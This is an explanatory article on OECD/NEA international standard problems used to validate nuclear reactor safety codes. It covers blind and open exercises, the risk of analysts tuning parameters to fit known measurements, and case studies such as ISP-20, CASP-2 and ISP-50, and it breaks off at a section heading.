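# International standard problems for validating nuclear safety analysis codes

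## What an international standard problem is and why reactor safety uses them

An international standard problem (ISP) is an exercise in which organisations from several countries calculate the same reactor safety experiment, each with its own analysts and computer code, and compare their results with the measurements. The purpose is to find out how far to trust the codes that plant owners and regulators use to predict how a reactor would behave in an accident. The sponsor is the Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations (CSNI), which the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) set up in 1973 as a forum for scientists, engineers and regulators. For each exercise, a laboratory or institute acts as host organisation, which specifies the task, holds the data and writes the comparison report.

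### Why engineers calculate accidents

Most of the early exercises dealt with the loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), in which a break lets cooling water escape from the reactor. In a pressurised-water reactor, that water is close to 300 °C and stays liquid only because it is held at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. When a pipe breaks, the pressure drops sharply, the water boils violently and much of it escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so emergency pumps and tanks must refill the vessel before the metal tubes around the fuel overheat.

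Code predictions of an accident can't be tested on a real power station, because a full-scale test would wreck the plant, might release radioactivity, and would cover only one of very many cases, with one size of break, in one place, and one set of pumps working. Real accidents are of limited help because a plant's instruments are meant for its operators, not for researchers. On 25 June 1979 a steam generator tube ruptured at the Doel-2 plant in Belgium, and the CSNI later used the event as ISP-20. According to Helmut Karwat's catalogue of the exercises up to 1999, *CSNI International Standard Problems (ISP)* (NEA, 2000), the recorded times were uncertain by two minutes, and some records were out of step with others by a further 20 minutes.

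So safety analysis rests on system codes, programs that calculate flow, pressure and temperature throughout the cooling system during an accident. The analyst first divides the plant into volumes, perhaps a few for each pipe and a stack of them for the core. This division is the nodalisation. For every volume the code then keeps accounts. The one for mass is the simplest:

V · dρ/dt = W(in) − W(out)

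Here V is the size of the volume, ρ the average density of its contents, and W the mass flowing in or out per second. A second balance covers energy, including the heat that the fuel adds and the steam generators remove. A third covers momentum, which changes as pressure differences, gravity and friction speed up or slow down the flow between neighbouring volumes. The code solves these balances for a short time step, updates every volume and repeats. Simpler codes treat steam and water as one mixture at one temperature, while more elaborate ones solve separate balances for each.

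The balances alone do not determine the result. It also depends on bubbles, droplets and films of water that the code does not resolve, since a single volume may be a metre long. The code's developers therefore use empirical formulas, fitted to experiments, for how strongly steam drags water along, how fast heat passes from a hot rod into a boiling mixture, and how much fluid can flow through the break each second. A formula fitted to one geometry can fail in another. In ISP-7, a French test in which water flooded a single hot tube from the inside, the formulas in the American code RELAP4 did not apply because its developers had derived them from bundles of rods.

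The exercises mainly concern best-estimate codes, which aim to predict what would really happen. The alternative, a deliberately pessimistic calculation, can be suitable for licensing a plant, but it is hard to check against a measurement because its author expects it to predict a worse outcome than the one measured.

Boundary and initial conditions are the outside influences and starting state that a calculation takes as given, such as the moment when a pump stops or the opening pressure. An experiment supplies these along with the measurements. A separate-effects test isolates a single process, such as the flooding of one tube. An integral test simulates an accident in a scaled model of a whole system. The PKL facility in Erlangen, Germany, modelled a 1,300-megawatt plant at full height but with diameters that NEA gives as twelve times smaller, so its volume and power were 1/145 of the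 plant's. Its designers kept the full height because gravity drives the natural circulation of water once the pumps stop. Electric heaters replaced the fuel, as they do in most such facilities. LOFT in Idaho was an exception, with a nuclear core of 1,300 short fuel rods at roughly 1/50 scale. The University of Pisa's PIPER-ONE had 1/2,200 of the volume of the boiling-water reactor it represented.

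### What separates a standard problem from a benchmark

Karwat sorted international comparisons by the measurement or known fact against which the organisers judge the submitted results. In a standard problem, the organisers judge the results against the measurements from the experiment.

In a computational benchmark, participants solve the same set of equations, and the organisers compare the numerical methods. An exact mathematical solution can serve as the reference, but usually none exists. Karwat's foreword for NEA describes the difficulty of then deciding who is closest to reality as "often insurmountable". Even codes that agree with one another may share a mistake. The third kind of comparison, the round-robin test, is for inspection techniques. Several teams examine the same piece of steel for flaws. In the PISC trials, the organisers planted the flaws beforehand and cut the steel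 open afterwards to check.

An experiment provides real data, but it tests every part of a calculation at once. This made the results of ISP-3, in 1976, hard to interpret. Fourteen institutions calculated how a heated vertical tube emptied itself of water, and their results diverged widely. The possible causes included the formulas for flow out of the tube, the nodalisation, and confusion about the initial conditions, and the participants could not agree on common conclusions. One recommendation was to repeat the work with the same empirical formulas for everyone and compare the results with an agreed "benchmark solution", so that only the numerical methods would differ.

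The terminology has never been strict. Outside the CSNI, people often call ISP-type exercises benchmarks, and NEA's *WGAMA ISP-53*, the web page for a current standard problem, calls the exercise's phases "open benchmark" and "blind benchmark". The definition has also loosened. In Karwat's definition, the calculations are compared with each other "and above all" with an experiment, while in a news item, NEA (2025), they are compared with each other "or" with an experiment. Karwat's definition is more useful, because without measurements the exercise is no different from a benchmark that has no answer to check the calculations against.

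The official aims are in NEA's *CSNI International Standard Problem Procedures* (2004), the rulebook for hosts and participants. There are seven:

1. to understand postulated and actual accidents better;
2. to compare how well best-estimate codes predict controlled experiments and real plant events, and so raise confidence in them;
3. to bring out deficiencies in the codes;
4. to help users see the limits of their simulations and become better at the work;
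5. to provide information for quantifying the uncertainty of the codes;
6. to suggest experiments that would clear up remaining ambiguities;
7. to judge whether the codes are efficient and practical, as well as accurate.

An international standard problem has no pass mark and does not aim to rank the participants. The second and fourth aims are also harder to separate than they appear in the list. When a calculation disagrees with the measurement, the fault may lie with the code or with the person who set up the calculation. The exercises repeatedly showed a user effect, in which analysts with the same code version and the same specification got different results.

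### From one pipe to 46 exercises

For ISP-1, in 1973, the Aerojet Nuclear Company in Idaho Falls asked six institutions, all of them American, to calculate what happened in a straight steel pipe about 4 metres long and 7 centimetres wide. The pipe held water at 240 °C and 7 megapascals, around 70 times atmospheric pressure, behind a glass disc. When the disc broke, in about a thousandth of a second, the water burst out and boiled. Seven pressure gauges, seven temperature sensors and two X-ray density instruments recorded the event.

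The codes of the day assumed that water and steam were always at the same temperature. The main finding was that this assumption fails when pressure drops so fast, because some of the water briefly stays liquid even though it is hot enough to boil. Although the rig was simple, the measurements of the starting temperature along the pipe were unreliable.

ISP-2 again involved only American institutions, five in total. From ISP-3 on, organisations from many countries took part, and by the early 1990s ISP-27, a small-break test on the French BETHSY facility, had 25 participating institutions from 19 countries. German hosts proposed 12 of the exercises in the catalogue, and American hosts proposed 10.

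The catalogue classifies 18 of the 46 exercises as integral tests of coolant systems, 16 as separate-effects tests and 10 as tests of the containment, the building meant to hold back whatever escapes from the reactor. One combined coolant system and containment, and one was seismic. Over time, the subjects moved towards severe accidents, in which the fuel is damaged. After ISP-23, on a pipe rupture in a large German containment, the recommendation was to run no more exercises of that kind and turn to severe accidents. Later hosts heated fuel bundles until they broke down, let molten metal erode concrete, and tracked hydrogen (or helium as a safer substitute) through the rooms of a containment. In ISP-39, the European Commission's laboratory at Ispra dropped 125 kilograms of molten uranium and zirconium oxide into a two-metre pool of water. Other exercises dealt with aerosols, the fine airborne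 particles that carry radioactive material, and ISP-41 dealt with the chemistry of iodine under radiation. In the seismic exercise, Japanese engineers shook two reinforced-concrete walls on a very large shaking table until the walls failed.

### Fewer than half were clearly blind

People tend to think of standard problems as blind predictions. In a blind exercise participants submit their calculations before they see the measured results; in an open one the results are available before they calculate. A double-blind exercise withholds something more, such as earlier data from the facility or the actual test conditions, though usage varies. The NEA's procedures recommend blind exercises where possible, but the record up to 1999 is much more mixed:

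| What the catalogue entry describes | Exercises |
|---|---|
| A blind part, with or without an open one | 22 |
| Open only | 16 |
| Not stated | 8 |
| Total | 46 |

This count covers every exercise with its own entry, including three on containment and the seismic one, which have no ISP number. It excludes ISP-32, which the organisers cancelled. An exercise counts as blind if any part of it was blind. Two of the 16 open exercises, ISP-10 and ISP-19, are described only as "post-test". This is slightly weaker evidence that they were open, since a host can run a test first and still withhold the results. About 13 of the 22 blind exercises also included calculations made after the results were released, so around nine were blind throughout.

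Published totals of international standard problems differ. Karwat's foreword gives a total of 47 exercises, but there are only 46 entries, probably because the total includes the cancelled exercise. *International Standard Problems and Small Break Loss-of-Coolant Accident (SBLOCA)* (Aksan, 2008) gives "some forty-eight", which may be the highest exercise number the CSNI had issued by then.

### The programme since ISP-50

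ISP-50 used ATLAS, a Korean model of the APR1400 reactor, to study a break in a line that injects emergency water straight into the reactor vessel. It had a blind phase and then an open one. Choi, Baek and colleagues report 16 calculations from 11 organisations for the open phase in *OECD International Standard Problem ISP-50 on the ATLAS DVI Line Break Test*. The NEA published the final report, *ATLAS Test, SB-DVI-09*, in February 2012.

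After that, reports in the numbered series stopped appearing. The NEA list of CSNI reports has no standard problem among its titles from 2015 to early 2026, while more than twenty titles include the word "benchmark". Many of these reports cover other subjects, such as concrete structures or electrical systems, but some look much like standard problems under another name. For instance, a 2025 report covers a benchmark built around a single PKL experiment, J4.2.

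As that experiment suggests, much of the work moved to NEA joint projects, in which several countries share the cost and data of a series of experiments and calculate the tests among themselves. Two of these projects, ATLAS-3 and ETHARINUS, devoted a joint workshop in Barcelona to such calculations (NEA, *Joint Workshop on Analytical Activities*, 2023). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a separate body based in Vienna, has its own series. In one exercise, participants calculated two small-break tests for heavy-water reactors, a type with few entries in the CSNI's list. The *OECD NEA CSNI state of the art report on scaling* distinguishes the IAEA's "International Collaborative Standard Problems" from the NEA's ISPs, and readers who see "standard problem" in a title should check which agency ran it.

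International standard problems (ISPs) continue alongside benchmarks and joint projects. The 2023 NEA mandate of the CSNI's Working Group on the Analysis and Management of Accidents still includes organising them, and the group's web page, NEA's *Working Group on Analysis and Management of Accidents (WGAMA)*, lists three among its activities. ISP-51, led from China, concerns experiments on advanced core cooling. ISP-52, proposed by the members of the ETHARINUS joint project, uses a PKL test in which tubes rupture in several steam generators. By July 2025 its participants had finished the blind phase and were presenting open calculations, along with some for full-size plants. Framatome, which operated PKL, has dismantled the facility, so nobody can repeat the test there.

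ISP-53 covers reflooding, the stage of a LOCA when emergency water rises through the hot core. The French safety authority ASNR chose four tests on electrically heated bundles of 49 rods, two with intact rods and two with rods swollen as overheated fuel rods would be. Participants first calculated the intact bundle knowing the test results, then the swollen bundle without knowing them. They presented these blind calculations at a meeting in Paris in June 2025, before ASNR revealed the measurements on the last day, according to NEA's *Progress in the ASNR COAL reflooding experiments* (2025). A third phase, in which they recalculate the swollen bundle knowing the measurements, was due to begin at the end of July. According to NEA's *Working Group on Analysis and Management of Accidents marks 25th anniversary* (2025), all three task groups reported progress that September, but none had a final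 report in the CSNI's list by early 2026.

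## Choosing the experiment and deciding what participants may know

A standard problem starts with a country that has an experiment to offer. Under the NEA's 2004 procedures, this lead country sends a written proposal to the CSNI working group that covers the subject, at least 30 days before the group's next meeting, and names the laboratory that would act as host. The proposal can be short, with just enough detail for the group to judge whether existing codes can handle the problem. The host supplies the rest only if the CSNI adopts the proposal.

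### From proposal to endorsement

The lead country has to describe the physical processes at work in the test and explain the purpose, so that other countries can see what they would gain. It describes the facility with drawings, materials and the boundary and initial conditions. It also states how many instruments there are and where, how accurate they should be, how quickly they respond and how often the recording system samples them. If the exercise is to be blind, the lead country states how long it will withhold the data. For an event at a real plant, it must also describe what the operators did and when, and the condition of the auxiliary systems.

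The working group picks from the proposals, identifies the participants and sets the dates. The host then fills in a standard form covering the safety significance of the work, its likely users, the schedule and the funding. A Programme Review Group comments on the form, and the CSNI endorses the exercise, asks for changes or rejects it.

The group's two main criteria are relevance to the aims of the programme and the group's own priorities, and the availability of suitable codes and models. The quality of the measurements is not among the criteria, although the proposal has to describe it. This is an odd omission, because the codes are judged against the measurements. According to Karwat's NEA catalogue, the instruments in ISP-3, the test that left participants unable to agree on conclusions, were inadequate for the purpose of the exercise. Besides favouring blind exercises, NEA encourages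 hosts to include an evaluation of code uncertainty and to follow up with a calculation for a full-size reactor or a larger experiment.

### Separate effects or a whole system

Errors are easier to locate in a separate-effects test, but the test supports only a narrow conclusion. Karwat's entry for ISP-7, the single flooded tube, includes a warning that the results did not represent the codes' ability to predict the behavior of a whole plant.

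Isolating one process is also difficult. ISP-14, in 1984, used a bundle of 48 electrically heated rods whose metal cladding swelled and burst. The host wanted to test calculations of the cladding's behavior alone, so it gave participants the coolant flow and the heat transfer coefficients, which express how readily heat passes from rod to coolant. This did not fully isolate the cladding's behavior, because calculating the swelling required more accurate local temperatures than the fluid codes could provide.

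The French hosts of ISP-19, a test on a bundle of 25 real nuclear fuel rods, let participants choose how much help they wanted. At the lowest level of help the hosts recommended, participants knew the power of the bundle and the state of the coolant entering it, and had to calculate everything else. At the highest level, they also received the measured cladding temperatures and the gas pressure inside the rods, so the exercise no longer tested their calculations of those quantities and left little to calculate except how the cladding deformed.

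An integral test combines these parts, so an error in the break flow changes the pressure, which changes when the emergency pumps start. This is closer to what a safety analyst needs to know, but a mismatch is harder to trace to its cause. Small facilities also have peculiarities. In ISP-21, heat losses and the small size of the PIPER-ONE rig caused some untypical behaviour.

### A real accident as the test case

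ISP-20 avoided the problem of scale because it was based on a tube rupture at Doel-2, a 392-megawatt power station. The plant was heating up, with its coolant at about 255 °C and 155 times atmospheric pressure, when a tube broke in one of its two steam generators. Each generator contains 3,260 thin tubes that separate the reactor's water from the water that boils to drive the turbine. At first, about 15 kilograms of reactor coolant leaked through the break every second. Eight institutions from five countries recalculated the event in 1986 and 1987 with access to the plant records. *A Few Examples of ISPs Addressing Specific Reactor Safety Problems* (2008), a retrospective from the French safety institute IRSN, describes ISP-20 as unique because it used a real incident at a commercial plant.

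The records were poor. Besides the clock errors of up to 20 minutes, the instruments were imprecise. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI0071 DOEL2/SGTR* (1988), the data sheet for the event, gives a tolerance of about 1.5% for temperatures and 1.3% for the reactor's pressure, but 16% for the water level in the steam generators. The records also lacked information on the action of the steam relief valves, the steam dump system and the feedwater controls, which Karwat lists as indispensable for recalculating such an event. An analyst who does not know when a relief valve opened has to guess how much steam escaped, and that guess may account for any mismatch between the calculation and the measurements.

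Plant dimensions are often commercial secrets, so the hosts supplied the plant data as a ready-made input file for the code RELAP5/MOD2. Such a file already existed, and Stubbe (1986), in *Assessment Study of RELAP-5 MOD-2 Cycle 36.01*, had tested that code against the same accident. A shared file protects the owner's secrets and spares participants from building a model from drawings. It also gives everyone the same nodalisation, including any mistakes in it, so agreement between participants means less than if each had built a model independently.

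The participants did change the input file. Their results for the reactor's own cooling system were acceptable, but their changes produced a large scatter in the results for the steam generators. The level gauges were also least accurate there, so the plant record was of little use for judging which results were right. Karwat concluded that an input file is an acceptable substitute for secret data if someone has validated it, for instance against the plant's commissioning tests. He thought ISP-20 gave only a qualitative indication of whether the codes' models hold at full size. He recommended more exercises of this kind for plants with high-quality recording systems, but none of the later exercises in his catalogue used a real accident.

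### What a host can withhold

A host can withhold the actual test conditions as well as the results. In a blind exercise held before the test, participants can know only the planned conditions. If the test has already been run, the host can release the measured conditions and withhold everything else, as the German hosts of ISP-31 did with a test on a melting fuel bundle.

Karwat calls ISP-15 and ISP-33 "double-blind" without defining the term, while *ISP33 standard problem on the PACTEL facility* (1995) describes ISP-33 only as "blind". An organiser who uses the term "double-blind" should list what information participants did not have.

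NEA does not explain why it prefers blind exercises, but one clear reason is that they prevent analysts from adjusting a code to fit the measurements. Codes contain numbers that the analyst can change, such as the break-flow multiplier, which scales how much fluid the code lets out through the break. An analyst who has seen the measured pressure curve can try multipliers until the calculated curve matches it, even if the code's physics is wrong. In ISP-22, an Italian test on the loss of feedwater, the codes reproduced the circulation of water inside the steam generators only when analysts tuned the parameters. Blind exercises also resemble the assessment of a real plant, where analysts have no measurements of the accident.

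Even so, NEA leaves it to the lead country to decide whether it can withhold the data, and there are good reasons not to. The records of a real accident may have circulated for years, or a test may go wrong. In ISP-30, a German experiment on molten metal eroding concrete, the melt splashed upwards and lost more than half of its metal. A blind prediction would have modelled the planned test rather than the one that took place. The hosts ran an open exercise and told participants about the splash, but the calculations still overestimated the amount of burnable gas. Open exercises are most informative when they reveal errors like this, because an error that persists when analysts know the results is hard to attribute to chance, whereas good agreement under those conditions is weak evidence.

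### Two double-blind exercises

For ISP-15, completed in 1984, the Swedish company Studsvik simulated a medium-sized break in a boiling-water reactor. Its FIX-II rig had 36 full-length heated rods and 1/777 of the volume of the Oskarshamn-2 plant. Seven institutions from seven countries sent in predictions before the test. They got the order and timing of events about right but were less accurate about when the rods would dry out and become wet again.

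Karwat attributes the differences partly to the codes' treatment of break flow and heat transfer, and partly to participants using the wrong initial conditions. The organisers also discussed possible errors in the data on those conditions but never resolved the question. Several participants recalculated the test afterwards. They corrected input errors, which is legitimate, but some also changed the break-flow multiplier or the nodalisation when they already knew the result.

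ISP-33 used PACTEL, a 1/305-scale Finnish model of the Russian-designed VVER-440 reactor. The experiment studied natural circulation, in which coolant flows without pumps. With the heaters at about 3.7% of nominal power, the operators drained 60 kilograms of water roughly every 900 seconds, and stopped when the rods began to heat up. Fifteen institutions from 12 countries took part, and the organisers received 21 calculations made before the test and 20 made after it.

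During the test, a safety valve at the top of the vessel leaked whenever the pressure peaked, which no participant could have predicted. The leak mattered because the experiment was about how the flow changes with the amount of water left in the system. Krepper reports in *ISP-33 Pre- and Posttest Calculations in the FZR Rossendorf* that the flow stagnated and the pressure rose after the second draining. The predictions differed most from the measurements in the times of stagnation and core heat-up, although Karwat does not attribute these errors to the valve.

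The later calculations were generally better, which Karwat attributes to participants now being able to include the leak and other experimental problems. This is plausible, but the participants had also received the measured results, so some of the improvement may have come from tuning. Freezing the code is a partial safeguard. *RELAP5 Assessment Against PACTEL Experimental Data* (Parzer, Mavko and Petelin, 1998) used a frozen version of RELAP5, which nobody could adapt to the test, but an analyst can still adjust the input. The behaviour of the loop seals, the low bends in the pipes where water collects, remained a problem even in the open calculations, which is better evidence of a weakness in the modelling than the errors that disappeared.

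### When open calculations do no better than blind ones

If knowing the measured results helped participants a great deal, open calculations should agree with the measurements much more closely than blind ones. Two German containment exercises, CASP-1 and CASP-2, offer a rare chance to test this. Both used a concrete model containment in Frankfurt, divided into rooms. In CASP-1, engineers released steam into a chain of six rooms. In CASP-2, they released hot pressurised water into a branched arrangement, which was closer to the accident that designers of real containments must assume.

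Germany also used each test for a blind national exercise. Karwat and Winkler describe the one based on the CASP-1 test in *Objectives and Results of the German Containment Standard Problem*. Twenty organisations took part, using 14 codes. The host gave every participant the measured flow and energy of the steam leaving the break, because a different kind of code is used to predict these. The predictions still spread more widely than the experimental error bands, and Karwat and Winkler called for more blind exercises.

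The CSNI versions were open, with 12 institutions in each. Six organisations also chose to submit blind calculations for CASP-2, before the measurements came out in April 1980. Nguyen and Winkler (1982), in *Comparison Report on OECD-CSNI Containment Standard Problem No.2*, found that the open results spread, on average, as widely as the blind ones. Nor did the spread shrink overall from the first open exercise to the second:

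| Quantity | Spread in CASP-1 | Spread in CASP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak pressure in the room with the break, first 2.5 seconds | 23% | 31% |
| Largest pressure difference between rooms | 18% | 45% |
| Pressure difference between the break room and the next room | 44% | 64% |
| Peak pressure in the containment | 54% | about 17% |

Each percentage is the gap between the highest and lowest calculations, divided by the measured pressure rise or pressure difference. The percentages leave out participants whose results were much further off than most, so the full spread was wider.

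The inputs to CASP-2 suggest that compensating errors, rather than an absence of tuning, explain the results. Participants chose values from 0 to 1 for the share of liquid water that the steam sweeps from room to room, and from 1,300 to 15,000 watts per square metre per degree for the heat transfer coefficient in the break room. Nguyen and Winkler could hardly connect these choices with the quality of the results, because the effects partly cancelled out. Participants who assumed that no water moved between rooms contradicted the experiment, but another wrong assumption could compensate for this error.

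The paint on the walls is another example. Most participants overestimated the peak pressure in the containment, and about six came close to the measured value. Two or three of those six assumed a coating much thinner than the specified minimum. A thinner coating lets more heat into the concrete, which lowers the calculated pressure. Knowledge of the CASP-2 results may have led participants to tune the thickness, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Belgian team had already assumed a coating of only 0.2 millimetres in its blind calculation.

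Analysts can also tune their calculations to earlier tests. Nguyen and Winkler noticed that the quality of the results depended on experience from CASP-1 and on knowledge of similar tests in the same building. A participant who has learned which settings work there can do well in a blind exercise without a better model. This is the best argument for double-blind exercises in which participants get no data from earlier tests at the facility.

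Two other features of CASP-2 weaken the comparison between open and blind results. The spread was about as large as the experimental uncertainty, including uncertainty in the break flow that every participant took as given, and seeing the results does not remove this uncertainty. The two sets of calculations also overlapped. In the open comparison, for example, the French team kept its blind calculations for two of the three time intervals. The finding therefore supports only the conclusion that access to the measurements did not by itself reduce the spread among the calculations. It doesn't show that open calculations are free of tuning, or that blinding is unnecessary.

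### Releasing the information in stages

NEA's procedures include a compromise that addresses much of the trouble in ISP-33. The host first gives participants the planned conditions so they can build and check their models. After the test, it releases the measured conditions, and participants repeat the calculation with very little change to the model. The host then releases the results. If the PACTEL hosts had reported the leaking valve along with the measured conditions, participants could have allowed for it without seeing its effect on the flow.

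An IAEA exercise on natural circulation followed this order, with a pre-test phase using the designed conditions and then a blind phase using the real ones. Organizers can also use two tests. In ISP-34, on the movement of radioactive aerosols, participants calculated a dry-air test with its results available, then a humid-air test without access to its results. ISP-53 later took a similar approach with intact and swollen rods.

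Staging has a limit because measured conditions can reveal part of the answer. The flow from the break, for example, is an input to a containment code but one of the main things a system code has to predict, so releasing it makes the exercise easier for system codes. The host has to decide in advance which measurements count as conditions and which as results.

### A short guide for organisers

| Choice | What it lets an organiser conclude | What it leaves unsettled |
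|---|---|---|
| Separate-effects test | Whether a code reproduces one process | Whether it can predict a whole plant |
| Integral test | Whether the parts of a code work together at the scale of the facility | Which part caused an error |
| Real plant event | Whether the modelling roughly holds at full size | Which of several similar calculations is best |
| Open exercise | Which errors persist even when analysts know the answer | Whether good agreement was a prediction or a fit |
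| Blind, with measured conditions | How well analysts and codes predict a test once they know how it ran | How much they owe to earlier tests in the same facility |
| Double-blind, with planned conditions only | How far off a prediction can be when little is known beforehand | Whether the code, the analyst or a fault in the test was responsible |
| Staged release | How much of the error came from wrong conditions | Whether improvements in the last, open stage came from tuning |

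## Running the exercise, from specification to reviewed report

After the CSNI endorses a proposal, the host has to describe its experiment so completely that analysts in other countries can calculate it without ever having seen the facility. This begins the second phase of a standard problem. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI International Standard Problem Procedures* (2004), the phase has five steps and an optional sixth:

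1. The host writes a specification and holds a first workshop.
2. The participants calculate the test and submit their results.
3. The host drafts a comparison report and discusses it with them at a second workshop.
4. The participants run sensitivity studies to find out why their results differ from the measurements.
5. The host writes the final report, and outside experts review it.
6. If the participants want one, they hold a further workshop on their follow-up work.

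ISP-50 is a good example to follow because its final report records the process in detail, down to the dates on which individual results arrived. The host, the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), proposed an exercise on its ATLAS facility in September 2007, chose the type of accident after talking to possible participants, and got the CSNI's approval in December 2008.

ATLAS has half the height and 1/288 of the volume of the APR1400, a Korean 1,400-megawatt reactor. Many pressurised-water reactors inject emergency water into the pipes leading to the reactor vessel, but the APR1400 injects it through four nozzles in the vessel itself, about 2 metres above those pipes. If one of the injection lines breaks, steam and water escape upwards through the downcomer, the ring-shaped gap inside the vessel wall, while emergency water from the other nozzles pours down the same gap. Few experiments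 had covered such a break. KAERI chose a break with half the cross-section of the nozzle because this size is at the limit of an industry requirement that the core stay covered with water.

| Stage | Official time limit | ISP-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and first workshop | 6 months after CSNI approval | Workshop after 4 months, final specification after 6 |
| Calculations | 6 months after the first workshop | 9 months to the extended deadline |
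| Preliminary comparison report | 6 months after submission | Scheduled for the month after the deadline |
| Second workshop | 2 months after that report | 3 months |
| Report to the CSNI | 2 years after approval | Nearly 3 years |
| Final document | 2 months after the CSNI accepts the report | February 2012 |

The official limits are those in the procedures' flowcharts. The accompanying text allows more time, with up to six months for the specification and another two for the workshop. Even under the flowcharts, a host that uses all the time allowed finishes the second workshop after 20 months, which leaves only four months for revision, peer review and a working group meeting. ISP-50 took more than three years, but it had two rounds of calculations. ISP-19, an open exercise with one round, took a year.

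### Writing the specification

The specification must include engineering drawings with every dimension and material, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency wants these prepared with "no assumptions on what is important". If the host leaves out a pipe bend because it seems irrelevant, it makes a modelling decision for every participant. Participants also need to know where each instrument sits and how accurate it should be at each stage of the test, so that they can divide the facility into volumes that match the points of comparison. If the host wants results at points where it has no measurements, it must say so and explain why.

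Participants should use the code's default settings and user guidelines, or explain why they did not. They should also run at least one calculation, if only as a sensitivity study, with the methods they would use for a real reactor. Otherwise, their calculations could look good but reveal little about everyday safety analysis.

The first workshop lasts a day and a half to two days. Participants can point out gaps in the specification before anyone has spent months on a model. The host should invite the developers of widely used codes, who can explain what their codes can and can't do, and the organisers of earlier exercises on the same subject. Throughout the exercise, the host answers questions in writing and copies everyone, so nobody gains an advantage by asking privately.

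KAERI sent out a draft specification in February 2009, 11 organisations discussed it in April, and the final version followed in June. KAERI asked participants to calculate 86 of the 1,250 measured quantities. It also offered them a ready-made model of ATLAS for the code RELAP5. According to NEA's final report, eight organisations took the model, and most of the Korean participants already had it. This helped people who did not know the facility but, as in ISP-20, also made the calculations less independent. Of the 13 organisations that submitted blind calculations, six had received the model from KAERI and four more were Korean.

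The specification still had gaps. While collecting results in the later open round, KAERI noticed that it had never asked for the highest rod temperature at each level of the core, and it had to request 12 more quantities. Participants also treated heat loss inconsistently. A test rig loses heat through its walls, so KAERI supplied extra power to compensate. Choi and colleagues report that most participants included this extra power in their models but one Korean team left it out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) included it in its blind calculation but not in its open one, while the company Korea Nuclear Fuel did the reverse. Choi and colleagues consider the right treatment open to dispute, but a specification could still require every participant to use the same one.

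### Calculating without the results

Along with their results, participants report the code version, any undocumented changes they made to it and why, the nodalisation, the time steps and the options they selected. They also list the specified conditions and the conditions they used. A mismatch between the two exposes an input error that could otherwise be mistaken for a weakness in the code.

KAERI ran the test in July 2009, repeating one from the year before. The two tests agreed very well, which is good evidence that ATLAS gives reproducible results. But data from a nearly identical experiment therefore existed before the blind phase began, so the exercise was blind only to the results of the 2009 run. One of the 17 blind calculations came from KAERI itself. Its error over the whole test was the fifth lowest of the 15 blind calculations that Choi and colleagues list, which does not suggest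 an unfair advantage.

In August the participants received the actual test conditions, but not the results. Their calculations were due at the end of 2009, but KAERI extended the deadline to 16 January 2010. Only seven of the 13 organisations met it, and the last calculation, from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, arrived on 22 February. According to the schedule in NEA's report, KAERI distributed the experimental results at a workshop in May, so the late calculations were probably blind too. This is less certain because, according to the same schedule, KAERI issued a test report in February.

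The last calculation to arrive also had the smallest error over the whole test. This is not evidence that the analysts had seen any measurements. Their institute was the last to join the exercise, which more naturally explains the delay, and its open calculation was no better than its blind one. But a firm deadline would have prevented the question. The American hosts of ISP-13 solved this problem by accepting late calculations but classifying them as open.

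### Comparing the results

The preliminary comparison report plots the calculations against the measurements, with error bands. It also lists the conditions each participant assumed and any differences between the planned and actual tests. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency also recommends comparing codes that have similar models, and comparing results from the same version of one code to show the user effect.

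At the second workshop, participants can challenge the host's interpretation of their work before it becomes the official conclusion. A code's developers can also invite its users to meet beforehand and report their conclusions about the code.

All the blind calculations in ISP-50 reproduced the general course of the accident. The pressure in the reactor's cooling system fell and then levelled off, the safety valves of the steam generators opened, steam pushed the water out of the loop seals, and the water level in the core dropped. But most calculations had large errors in the water levels in the core and downcomer and in the flow from the emergency tanks. They also predicted the break flow poorly, which Choi and colleagues had expected because a mixture of steam and water is hard both to model and to measure.

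A few participants apparently misunderstood the test conditions, even though KAERI had sent them out months before. They entered the core power over time, or the flow of emergency water, incorrectly. Such mistakes can show up early in a calculation. KOPEC, a Korean engineering company, submitted two blind calculations, and both had an error score of about 0.40 for the first 24 seconds, when nobody else's was above 0.16. (The score measures the gap between the calculated and measured curves, and lower is better.) The more difficult processes had hardly begun by then, so the cause was more likely the input than the code's physics. In the open round, KOPEC's score for the same period fell to about 0.10.

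### Finding out what went wrong

Step 4 begins only after the participants have submitted their reference calculations, so they can't quietly replace them with better ones. They can then vary the time step, the nodalisation or the code's options to find the cause of an error. They present this follow-up work at the second workshop if it is ready, and can add it to the final report as an appendix.

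KAERI held a complete open round for ISP-50. At the workshop in May 2010, several participants asked for more information about the test, and KAERI released 269 measured quantities, along with rod temperatures from 264 points in the core. It asked participants for 144 calculated quantities, many of them to show how conditions varied around the vessel. Participants submitted sixteen calculations between October 2010 and March 2011. Choi and colleagues attribute them to 11 organisations, but the submission record in NEA's report lists 14 organisations from 11 countries.

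The models differed greatly in detail. The NRC and KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden, both used the code TRACE, but the NRC's model had 94 volumes plus a three-dimensional component for the reactor vessel, while KTH's had 863 volumes. The University of Pisa used 823 volumes with RELAP5, and most of the others used between 100 and 300.

Most open calculations predicted the pressure in the cooling system much better than the blind ones had. This also improved the predicted timing of events, because pressure triggers most of them. But for the 12 calculations that had both a blind and an open version, the error over the whole test fell by only about 12% on average, and four of them became slightly worse.

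The break flow, which the blind calculations had predicted poorly, was now among the better results, partly because a few participants had adjusted the break-flow multiplier until the result looked reasonable. NEA's report describes this as undesirable and calls for more work on the break-flow models. Choi and colleagues also suspect that most participants corrected their calculations by tuning and by changing the nodalisation.

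Several errors remained even after participants had seen the results:

- Only three of the 16 calculations predicted which loop seals would clear.
- Most overestimated the pressure in the steam generators. Participants who modelled the heat that the generators lost to their surroundings came closer.
- In the test, cold emergency water mixed quickly with the hot water in the downcomer. Most calculations had it staying on one side. NEA's report attributes this to the one-dimensional treatment of flow in the codes, and the NRC's three-dimensional model did better.
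- The hottest rods were at the side of the core, not in the centre. No code reproduced this pattern correctly, and several calculations predicted a much higher peak that came too late.

KAERI also compared the amount of water in each part of the participants' models with the known dimensions of ATLAS. Only about half of the models met the standard, and the errors were much larger on the steam generators' side than in the reactor's cooling system. The check requires no data from the accident, so a host could run it before the blind calculations and send faulty models back for correction. This would remove a source of error unrelated to the physics of the accident.

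ISP-50 did not show that any code was better than the others. The groups of codes did about equally well.

### Four signatures

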